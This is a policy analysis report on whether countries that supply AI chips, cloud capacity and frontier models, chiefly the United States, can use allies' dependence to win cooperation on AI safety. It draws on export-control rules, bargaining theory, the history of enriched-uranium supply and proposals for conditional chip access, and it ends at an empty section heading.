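# The leverage of compute-supplying states over their allies in AI safety cooperation

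## Who supplies computing power and what safety cooperation asks of allies

A few companies supply the computing power (compute) that trains and runs artificial intelligence models, and most of them are subject to US law. US allies buy American chips, rent capacity from American data-centre companies and use American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. Some of these allies also work with American officials and companies to find and limit the dangers of those models. Supplying compute and models may give the US government leverage over that safety work, meaning the ability to get an ally to do what it otherwise would not because of what the supplier can give or withhold.

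In this report, a supplier state is one whose laws apply to firms that sell chips, cloud services or frontier models abroad. A dependent state gets most of its advanced compute or frontier models from firms under another state's laws. Most American allies are dependent in this sense, including some that make machinery essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands.

### Chips, clouds and models

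A country can depend on a supplier for chips, for time rented on someone else's chips through the cloud, or for access to a finished model that runs on remote machines.

The usual figures on chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of Epoch's estimates, reports that Nvidia, a Californian company, accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest. The estimates are based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and press coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists the companies covered as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, all of them American except Huawei. The estimates count chips by designer, so they do not show where the chips are made, which for the most advanced ones is largely Taiwan.

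Ownership probably matters more to an ally than design, because the owner decides who may use the machines. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had roughly a quarter and all Chinese companies together just over 5 per cent. Everyone else held under a quarter, including other American firms and every company and government in Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf. The count omits smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. It also converts all chips into one unit by their rated speed, which is only a rough guide to the work they do. Compute is counted by owner, so a Microsoft data centre in Sweden is Microsoft's, which seems the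 right method for a question about legal reach.

Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, measures cloud market share by revenue. In its figures for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of the world market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16 (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Among smaller providers, Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each, SpaceX/xAI had 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic had 2 each (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026). The American companies listed had 72 per cent in total. But these shares cover all rented infrastructure, including servers for ordinary websites and company databases. AI services make up about a third of that market, and the American share of AI services could be higher or lower than 72 per cent.

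Europe depends on the same three leaders even more heavily. They hold 70 per cent of its cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 per cent each. In *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), Chatham House expected this dependence to last despite Gaia-X, a European programme to build alternatives.

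Frontier models are hard to count this way. Revenue, users and queries would each give a different share, and downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough compute can run it) involves no sale. The compute data do show where the models run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies (OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; Anthropic from Google and Amazon). A ministry that signs contracts with both developers still relies on American data centres for each. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes the general point that models which look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

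A Chinese open-weight model is the obvious fallback for an ally that has the chips to run it. DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That single comparison from early 2025 is weak evidence of the gap today.

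### How fast each can go

If Washington refuses an export licence, no new chips arrive, but the installed ones keep working, so the damage builds up slowly. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* estimates that world AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, a country whose stock stopped growing would see its share of the world total fall to about 30 per cent of its original level within a year.

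A cloud provider can cut off a customer on the day it decides to, because it runs the machines and controls the accounts. The customer can move to another provider, but Marciniak notes that this may involve substantial costs if the customer has fitted its data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to a single provider. A developer can end access to a hosted model just as abruptly by blocking an account or a whole country. A model is often easier to replace than a cloud provider, unless the next-best model cannot do the job. An open-weight model on the ally's own machines keeps running regardless of what Washington or the developer decides.

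Even when a company is technically able to cut somebody off, a government needs a legal means of making it do so, and American law is far better developed for chips than for the other two.

### How an American export control reaches a buyer in an allied country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover a listed chip when it leaves the United States, when a foreign owner sends it to a third country, and when it changes hands within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover chips made abroad with specified American technology, so a processor shipped directly from Taiwan to Munich can fall under American law. BIS rewrote its chip controls in November 2026 but kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim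 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Exports that fall under the regulations do not always need a licence. Until November 2026, exporters needed one to ship to about 40 countries, or to ship anywhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to leak to prohibited users. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may add others. Buyers in Germany, Britain and Japan, which are not among the five, can usually take delivery without a licence but face a condition on use.

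Suppose a German company builds a data centre and orders Nvidia servers. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre, alone or together with linked centres, will give companies from China, Macau or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Large AI data centres hold many times that number. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the German company will not give information about its customers, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use. A prudent seller then will not deliver the servers, even if no American official has spoken to the buyer.

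The condition still applies after delivery. If the German company later rents that much capacity to a Chinese firm, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation, even though no chip has moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) concludes that chips already in a foreign data centre can come under a new licence requirement. The rule of thumb that installed chips keep running therefore holds only while their use stays within the permitted bounds. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without a new regulation, by notifying it that particular goods need a licence, if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up in the forbidden use.

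The same rule also affects some allied firms that design chips. Factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel as a country whose designers cannot qualify as authorised. Those without approved status face immediate disruption.

BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them in Southeast Asia, but BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden this since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, because the agency itself backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access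 and Congress has not passed it.

Even on BIS's reading, the control covers only what data centres rent to companies from restricted countries. It does not let Washington cut off American cloud services to the German government, which would probably require sanctions law or pressure on the companies. The November rule deleted the entry for model weights (a model's trained parameters) that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, had created. Export law can still apply to some models, and in June 2026 the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

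### What a partner has to do, and what it costs

Safety cooperation means joint work to find and limit dangers from AI models. Two government bodies often take part, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In practice, the work consists of a few tasks that differ considerably in what they require from a partner.

- Pre-release testing means that a government team examines a model before the developer sells it, for instance to see whether it helps people build weapons or break into computers. The partner must hire specialists whom the companies also want, build secure facilities and keep quiet about much of what it finds. It also needs the developer's consent, unless its own law compels access.
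- Shared evaluations involve an exchange of test questions, methods and results. A good test of dangerous biological knowledge is itself sensitive, and a test that leaks into training data loses much of its value.
- Incident reporting obliges companies or agencies to tell a partner when a model causes harm or slips out of control. Somebody has to receive the reports, and usually a law has to compel them. The partner exposes its own firms' failures, and perhaps weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet, to a foreign government.
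- Common standards cost freedom to legislate. Domestic firms pay to comply, and where the common standard is laxer than existing law, ministers have to defend the retreat at home.
- Joining an agreement costs almost nothing in money. It can tie the hands of later governments, and it may annoy a state that stayed out, which could be the supplier.

In pre-release testing, the dependent state is often the one asking for cooperation. The supplier side cooperates by granting access to an unreleased American model. Withdrawing that access as a punishment reduces the amount of safety work done, so it is a poor way to press an ally for more.

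### Safety cooperation and security conditions

Security conditions are terms that protect chips, models or know-how from theft, diversion or use by rivals. Governments and think tanks often discuss them together with safety, but the two need to be kept separate.

In November 2024, the American and British institutes cooperated on safety by publishing a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model they had examined before its release. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule, by contrast, are a security condition. BIS (2026) said they are meant to stop anyone getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A data centre in Munich can satisfy them by showing who its customers are, without reporting what the customers' models can do or whether anyone has tested them.

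Some measures serve both security and safety. Guarding model weights against theft, for example, keeps them from a rival and from a thief who would strip out the safeguards. It makes sense to classify a condition by what the partner has to do, regardless of how officials describe it. CNAS predicts that the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide will gain "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". But for the Gulf states, its summary recommends secure data centres and safeguards that keep those states from overtaking the American lead in compute. These are security conditions, so a partner's acceptance of them would not show that supplying compute wins cooperation on safety.

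### Explicit linkage and quiet neglect

A supplier can use an ally's dependence openly through explicit linkage, which means stating that supply or cooperation in one area depends on a concession in the same area or another. For example, it might offer an ally licences on the condition that the ally signs a testing agreement. The concession need not concern safety. A supplier might also withhold joint testing until its partner lowers a tariff.

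Quiet neglect is harder to identify because the supplier withholds staff, attention, licences or access without stating any demand. It may do so on purpose or because it is busy with something else, and the two look much the same to the partner, whose requests go unanswered either way.

Short of testimony or documents showing that officials had an approval ready and were ordered to hold it, comparing partners probably gives the best evidence of whether a delay is deliberate. If CAISI loses staff and every foreign institute waits longer for a reply, staffing explains the delay. If one institute waits while others in the same position do not, the delay has another cause. Timing is also useful evidence, especially when a delay begins with a dispute and ends when the dispute is settled. The partner's belief that it is being punished is much weaker evidence, since a government in a dispute tends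 to see any delay as a message.

Companies also affect allies' access, because they make their own decisions about where to sell. Chatham House observed that several American firms slowed product releases in Europe in early 2025, citing legal uncertainty. Those delays could have happened without any decision by officials in Washington. The US government is also not always united. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it, but the formal repeal did not come until November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity in the interim about which parts still applied. When the new rule was issued, BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. Such a delay creates real uncertainty for allies, but that uncertainty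 alone is not evidence of a strategy. Even deliberate neglect gives a supplier leverage only if the ally can work out what would end it.

An assessment of each case from 2025 and 2026 has to establish what the supplier gave or withheld, whether it wanted safety cooperation, security conditions or trade concessions in return, and what losses or opposition the restriction caused at home among exporters, legislators or voters. It is hardest to establish whether the partner then did something about AI safety that it would not have done anyway. An ally that already wanted joint testing might sign a testing agreement the week its chips arrive without the supplier having influenced its decision.

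## When dependence gives the supplier bargaining power

A country can rely on a supplier for something vital and still have no good reason to do what the supplier asks. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1940s about when such reliance gives the supplier influence, mostly with food, oil and manufactured goods in mind. They disagree mainly over whether the power to hurt a partner is enough, or whether the supplier also has to give something up to use it.

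### Trade dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman began the modern debate in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written with Nazi Germany's trade policy in mind. Hirschman distinguished two ways in which foreign trade makes a state stronger. Imports supply it with things it needs, including for war (the "supply effect"). Its trading partners also come to rely on the trade, so a government that can stop it can ask for favours in return for letting it continue (the "influence effect"). A partner's exposure depends on how much it gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to find other buyers or sellers, and how much political influence the people who live off the trade have at home.

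Dependence can give a supplier bargaining power even if no government planned it. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) quotes a passage in which Hirschman traced Germany's turn towards central and south-eastern Europe to the years before Hitler, when Germany was a debtor with a weak currency and found countries there in the same position. Hirschman thought ordinary trade between a big country and a small one already contained the elements of power. If he was right, the allies' reliance on Nvidia and Microsoft gives Washington influence, even though that reliance grew out of commercial decisions.

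Wagner used bargaining theory to argue that this does not follow. When two governments bargain over the terms of their trade, the one that needs the trade less can walk away more easily, so it normally gets the better price. But that price is already its reward for being less dependent. If it also wants a political concession, it has to give something up in return, such as part of the better price, and the exchange has to leave both governments better off than a deal about trade alone. Whether such an exchange exists has nothing to do with how unequal the dependence is, or even with which side is more dependent.

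Suppose a safety agreement would leave an ally 20 worse off and the supplier 30 better off. If the supplier offers chips on terms that are 25 better for the ally, each side comes out 5 ahead. If the agreement is worth only 15 to the supplier, no price leaves both of them better off. A supplier strong enough to extract 20 from the ally would then gain more by taking the 20 in money.

Wagner argues in a footnote that a large state that sets its tariffs to get all it can out of trade has nothing left to exchange for political influence. Trade concessions and safety cooperation draw on the same leverage, so a government that has used its chip supply to win an investment pledge has less to offer in exchange for joint testing. Washington has this leverage because private companies sell to allied buyers at a market price, which leaves the buyers with gains that Washington could threaten to take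 away. Nvidia presumably already takes some of those gains for its shareholders by charging high prices.

Wagner's argument assumes two governments that know everything relevant about each other, which he admits is a simplification. He suspects that adding more countries would make unequal dependence matter even less. But he allows that governments may value trade differently from markets, and that in a shortage a foreign supplier's bargaining power can exceed its market power, especially when something other than price determines who gets the goods. He had oil in mind, but the description also seems to fit advanced chips in years when Nvidia could not fill its orders.

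### Control of a hub

Hirschman and Wagner both considered pairs of trading countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks. Money, data and goods travel through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, and a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can collect information about what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as "a bargaining advantage over others".

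Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two theorists of interdependence, accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but they expected several hubs to coexist and inequalities to shrink as other countries filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman later challenged this view, arguing that large networks tend to produce lopsided structures and that the imbalances of power last. A handful of American companies own most AI compute, which currently fits Farrell and Newman's account better.

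A state with authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman test this by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the system through which banks tell each other about transfers, the United States and its allies can make the hub hand over data and exclude banks, as long as they agree among themselves. On the internet, the United States has the panopticon, because it can get data from its companies without asking any ally, but it lacks the chokepoint, because it has no domestic institutions for making those companies cut another country out.

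American export law applies to chips but not to cloud services for an allied government, so chips look more like financial messaging and those services look more like the internet. The customer checks in the November 2026 chip rule add a small panopticon effect.

This theory explains well how much damage a state can do, but it explains less about how much a state is willing to suffer to do it. Farrell and Newman open with the American decision in May 2018 to reimpose sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, many of which fell on foreign companies that might have had no presence in the United States. Washington went ahead despite protests from European governments because it cared a great deal about Iran. A government that cares less about AI safety than Washington did about Iran could control an equally central hub and never use it to promote AI safety.

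### A simple model of a threat

A small model of a single threat can hold most of these ideas. The supplier tells its partner to accept some safety measure or lose its supply. L is what the partner would lose in a cut-off, after replacing whatever it can. C is what the safety measure would cost it. And p is the probability, in the partner's estimation, that the supplier would really carry out the cut-off after a refusal. The partner complies if

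p × L > C

The supplier has a sum of its own to do. K is what carrying out the threat would cost it, which includes damage to its relations with the ally and the domestic cost (losses and opposition at home). V is what the partner's compliance is worth to it. The threat is credible only if

K < V

Strictly speaking, this second condition is too weak. Once the partner has refused, a cut-off benefits the supplier only if it makes this partner give way later or persuades other partners to give way sooner. If those outcomes are doubtful, K needs to be well below V.

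Both conditions affect p. A partner that knew K and V exactly would set p at 1 or 0. In practice it has to guess them from congressional hearings, newspapers and how earlier threats ended, so p usually lies in between.

All the numbers in the table are invented. At the starting point, the partner would lose 100 from a cut-off and thinks there is a 50% chance of one. The supplier's loss of 20 is made up of 5 from damaged relations and 15 from domestic harm.

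| Case | Expected loss from refusing (p × L) | Cost of complying (C) | Cost of cut-off to supplier (K) | Value of compliance (V) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Partner complies |
| Better outside option | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Partner refuses |
| Higher domestic cost | falls towards 0 | 20 | 35 | 30 | Threat not credible |
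| Supplier values safety little | falls towards 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 | Threat not credible |
| More expensive demand | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 60 | 20 | 30 | Partner refuses |

An outside option is whatever the partner can fall back on, such as another supplier or an open-weight model on its own machines. The substitute does not have to be as good as the original. In this example the partner starts refusing once L drops below 40, so replacing a little over 60 per cent of what a cut-off would take away is enough. But the substitute must be ready, or nearly ready, when the threat comes.

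When the domestic cost doubles from 15 to 30, the partner is exactly as dependent as before, since a cut-off would still lose it 100. But the supplier would now lose 35 to enforce something worth 30. A partner that follows American politics will notice this, and will refuse once it puts the chance of a cut-off below 0.2. A less informed partner may go on complying for a while, so a threat the supplier would not carry out can still work until a partner tests it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which American chip companies fought and Washington abandoned, is the obvious example of a domestic cost that a supplier was not prepared to bear.

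The same failure occurs when the supplier values safety little, even without exporters' involvement. This case also raises Wagner's objection again, in a stronger form. Suppose the cut-off did so little harm to the supplier that K fell to 5. The supplier could then force through a safety measure worth 15 to itself, but it would gain more by demanding a tariff cut worth 20 to itself, at a loss of 20 to the partner. It would have real leverage but would use it for trade instead of safety.

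A supplier may be stricter about security conditions than about safety cooperation, even with the same ally and the same chips. If it puts a value of 80 on keeping its chips away from a rival, enforcement is worthwhile even at the higher domestic cost in the third row. An ally that has watched Washington enforce its rules on Chinese customers would therefore be wrong to conclude that Washington would be equally strict about testing.

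### Allies and rivals

A government that gives in to a threat has to accept the measure demanded, and it may also look weak and lose something it will miss in the next dispute. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) builds a theory of economic coercion on these longer-term effects. A government threatened by a rival expects many more disputes and worries about how a concession will affect all of them, while one threatened by an ally expects fewer and can look mainly at the immediate gains and losses.

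In the model, an ally might add 5 to C for this reason, and a rival might add 40. Both face an expected loss of 50, so the ally, whose C is now 25, complies, while the rival, whose C is now 60, refuses.

The expectation of conflict affects the supplier too, in the opposite direction. The supplier will accept a long deadlock with a rival because it gains from the rival's weakness and from its own reputation for toughness. It doesn't gain in these ways against an ally, so Drezner expects it to threaten an ally only if the ally would suffer much more than the supplier. He predicts that states rarely coerce their allies but get a lot when they do, whereas they often coerce their rivals for little gain.

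Drezner introduces the theory with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product but did not make it give up any Kuwaiti territory. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it stop building new settlements. The loss to Israel was much smaller, and the United States did not threaten force. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused the American terms and lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted them that August.

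The Israeli case supports the theory, but it also shows how difficult success can be. President George H. W. Bush had to take on one of the strongest foreign-policy lobbies in Washington, and he got his concession only after a year and a change of government in Israel. Formal alliance is also not the deciding factor in this theory, because an ally that expects a new demand every few months, over tariffs one time and technology rules the next, has some of a rival's reasons to hold out.

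### Threats that work and leave no record

Most research on sanctions has found that they usually fail. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that researchers have been looking at the wrong cases. A cut-off hurts both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer it should concede as soon as it believes the threat. The supplier therefore imposes sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided they can bear them.

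This is a selection problem, because recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. It is particularly bad for security disputes between allies. The target does not want its voters or other governments to know that it gave in, and the supplier often prefers not to embarrass an ally. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the standard collection of 116 sanctions cases, only five of which ended at the threat stage. They coded four of those five as complete successes, compared with a success rate of 34 per cent overall.

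To get around the secrecy, Drezner studied American disputes in which the law requires officials to make their threats openly. He collected 195 from other scholars' work, covering foreign trade barriers, labour standards in developing countries and environmental protection. A case counted as a success only if the target changed its policy and carried out the change.

The United States only threatened sanctions in 69 per cent of these disputes, and it succeeded in 66.7 per cent of those cases. Where it imposed sanctions, it succeeded in 41.7 per cent. The gap was widest in the labour disputes, where 15 of 26 threats worked and none of the seven impositions did. In the trade disputes the difference was weaker and narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Across all three groups, threats alone accounted for 90 of the 115 successes, so a study limited to imposed sanctions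 would miss more than three-quarters of them.

These figures do not mean that a threat has a two-in-three chance of working on an ally reluctant to share its AI test results. The disputes followed public procedures, and officials probably chose targets they expected to give way. Drezner himself points out that governments may decide against threats that look hopeless, which would bias the record the other way. Targets may also avoid annoying the sender in the first place, so that no threat is needed.

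Because of the selection problem, researchers who find no American threat to cut off an ally's chips over AI safety can't tell from that alone whether private threats worked perfectly or were never made. Only other evidence can distinguish these cases, such as a partner dropping a well-established policy just before it receives a licence.

### Why neglect is cheap and gets so little

Drezner restricts economic coercion to cases with an articulated demand, which excludes quiet neglect. Neglect still fits the model, and it appeals to the supplier mainly because K is tiny. CAISI can leave a foreign institute's message unanswered without any American company losing a sale or any senator hearing about it. K is larger when officials hold up chip licences, because the exporter notices, but they can still blame the workload. A supplier that puts almost no value on the partner's cooperation can accept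 the consequences of such neglect.

The difficulty lies with the partner. The condition p × L > C quietly assumes that a partner which complies will keep its supply. More precisely, it should complete the comparison with a second probability, the chance of a cut-off even after it has complied:

(p if it refuses − p if it complies) × L > C

If the supplier makes a clear demand and keeps its word, the second probability is zero and nothing changes. If the supplier neglects the partner, the partner does not know what would count as complying. If it expects the same treatment whatever it does, the two probabilities are equal, and it has no reason to incur C, however dependent it is.

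The partner can guess what annoyed Washington. Suppose it faces a 0.5 chance of losing 100 and can think of five equally likely causes. Giving way on one of them has a one-in-five chance of ending the trouble, so it reduces the partner's expected loss by 10. If that means giving up something worth 20, the partner does better not to concede. In practice, an ambassador might pass on a hint, and if the hint is clear enough, Washington is making a demand rather than neglecting the partner.

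A neglected partner's sensible response is to reduce L by finding other suppliers. Hirschman came close to this point when he reconsidered his own theory in *Beyond Asymmetry* (1978). He argued that a large country is busy with its great-power rivals and gives little thought to its smaller partners, while a smaller partner thinks constantly about its dependence and works to loosen it. This difference in attention favors the smaller country, and over enough years it may matter more than the larger country's trade advantage.

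### Enriched uranium and the European allies

Nuclear fuel is a test case with a known outcome. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the readily fissile isotope than natural uranium. Until the early 1970s, the United States did nearly all of the enrichment for the non-communist world. This made enrichment a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop the rest. West German and Italian electricity companies had almost nowhere else to buy enriched uranium.

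In the summer of 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's uranium enrichment plants, stopped taking new orders because it had committed all the capacity it expected to have. The government wanted private companies to build the next plant, but they did not. Some foreign customers also learned that contracts they had considered firm were now conditional.

The United States cut off future supply without making any demand, such as that the Europeans accept inspections or give up technology. They therefore had nothing to concede and could only look for enrichment elsewhere. Some bought it from the Soviet Union, and several governments were already building plants of their own. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment together through a company called Urenco. France had founded Eurodif in 1973 with partners including Italy,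 Spain and Belgium.

Both ventures predated the American decision, so it cannot have created them. France wanted nuclear independence anyway, and all the governments involved wanted a share of the business for industrial reasons. But the closing of the order books brought the two companies anxious customers and made a large investment much easier to defend. Eurodif's plant in the Rhône valley started production in 1979 and was planned to supply roughly ninety large reactors.

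The United States made its demand explicit in 1978, four years after the order books closed. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act set stricter terms for American nuclear exports and required the president to renegotiate existing agreements. The most contentious term was a right of consent before anyone reprocessed fuel of American origin, which means chemically separating plutonium from the used fuel. Washington's agreements with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, did not give it that right.

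The Act gave Euratom thirty days to agree to negotiate. Euratom let the deadline pass, with France the most firmly opposed to talks, and in April 1978 the United States stopped licensing shipments of enriched uranium to the Community. In July Euratom agreed to hold talks, and the shipments resumed. A reactor runs for about a year on a load of fuel, so the three-month interruption did little harm. Chips that are already installed would similarly keep running if new shipments stopped.

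For a long time, Washington got only talks. The Act allowed exports to Euratom to continue for two years during the negotiations and let the president extend that period a year at a time, which Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton all did. The new agreement took effect only in 1996. It gave the United States the consent right on paper, but it also gave Euratom long-term advance consent to reprocess.

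The model accounts for most of this. Urenco and Eurodif made L smaller each year. K was high because a cut-off would have sent European customers to those two companies for good and caused a quarrel within the Atlantic alliance. The law stated a clear demand and set a date, but successive presidents evidently did not think that consent over reprocessing in countries like Belgium was worth those consequences. We cannot tell from this episode how the Europeans would have behaved without an enrichment industry of their own. They might have given in by 1980, or the presidents might have signed the same extensions anyway.

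### Allies that gave way

Other American allies did give way over nuclear technology, and on larger questions than a consent right. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons by making American protection conditional on West German restraint. A common account holds that this protection reassured Bonn and so removed its need for a bomb, but Gerzhoy argues that reassurance was not enough. West Germany faced Soviet forces across its border and had no other protector of comparable strength. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

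*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) shows a broader pattern, using statistics on countries between 1950 and 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already running. Miller argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the penalties into law, the prospect of sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose. Drezner's selection problem applies here too, because a count of sanctions, or even of specific threats, misses the states that were deterred before they had a programme.

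When Congress requires a penalty by statute, the partner's estimate of p depends less on whether a particular president would find the cut-off worthwhile. The president's judgment still matters somewhat, as the yearly extensions for Euratom show, because such laws usually allow the president to avoid imposing the penalty.

South Korea is one of the five threat-only cases in the Hufbauer collection. In the mid-1970s, Seoul planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the financing of South Korea's power reactors and the country's security relationship with the United States. Seoul cancelled the order in early 1976. France was willing to supply the plant, but South Korea had no alternative to American troops.

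The West German record complicates the conclusion that threats to military protection work and threats to fuel supply do not. West Germany gave up nuclear weapons under pressure, but later, as a member of Euratom, it held out with its neighbours over reprocessing. It depended on American troops about as much in 1978 as it had in 1969. The main change was in what the United States wanted. Successive administrations had been willing to risk the alliance to keep West Germany from getting a bomb, but none would do so for a right of consent over used fuel.

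## Proposals to make chip access conditional on safety commitments

In 1978 Congress attached a condition to exports of American nuclear fuel but gave presidents some discretion in enforcing it. Several researchers have proposed explicitly linking compute to safety in a similar way, so that a country could buy large quantities of AI chips only if it regulated the development of dangerous models. The proposals differ over who would judge a country's rules and what the country would lose if they fell short. The earliest proposal treats a chip ban as optional.

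### Three strategies for American exports

Sam Winter-Levy's December 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and describes three strategies for exporting American AI technology: control, diffusion and leverage.

Supporters of control would keep the best chips and model weights within a small group of close allies. They tend to expect enormous advances within a few years, and they worry that a less friendly host would steal a model or seize a data centre. They also argue on safety grounds that a race among three or four countries leaves each of them less time for testing than a race between two. Under this strategy, whether a country gets chips depends on its alignment with Washington, so a close ally does not need to offer a safety commitment in return.

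Supporters of diffusion want the United States to sell chips widely and quickly, before Chinese companies establish themselves. Many of them think AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, and that the main effect of restrictions is that American firms lose customers. They also argue that India and the United Arab Emirates, which had tentatively joined American-led work on AI safety, might leave if Washington restricted their access to compute.

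Under the strategy of leverage, a compute-supplying state bargains with each country separately. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed using this bargaining to obtain commitments on safety and security. In return for chips or model weights, a country might have to report AI incidents, set up a national safety institute and hold its companies to the G7's Hiroshima Process commitments for AI developers. It might also have to guard model weights, check who rents its data centres and keep a register of chips, mainly for security.

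Others would ask for different things, such as a break with Huawei, a smaller trade deficit or support in United Nations votes. O'Keefe wanted to limit the demands to preventing global catastrophes, but nothing in the strategy itself imposes that limit. By Wagner's reasoning, Washington would have to choose among these demands.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A group of governments would found it and agree on minimum standards for AI developers and data centres. The organisation would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips to those countries,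 but the proposal does not require it.

An uncertified country would therefore lose customers first, and would lose access to chips only if the members went further. This affects who holds the leverage, because any large market, such as the European Union or Japan, can enforce an import ban, but only the few states that can block the supply of chips can enforce a chip ban.

The model for conditional chip access comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's regulator does not meet international safety standards. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations against money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much this has reduced money laundering.

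Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic form of enforcement from a strong one. In the basic form, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Members would then punish violators by default and would need a new political decision to spare them. More governments would hesitate to join under the strong form. Trager and colleagues also think the departure of one important state could start a cascade that reduced the strong form to the basic one, if the agreement survived at all.

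*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, treats a club of like-minded countries as a separate option from the international regime it proposes. A club would be quicker to set up and better at keeping secrets, but countries outside it would see it as less legitimate. The difference between the two may be small at the start, since the paper suggests beginning the regime with just a few major players.

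### Withholding the chips

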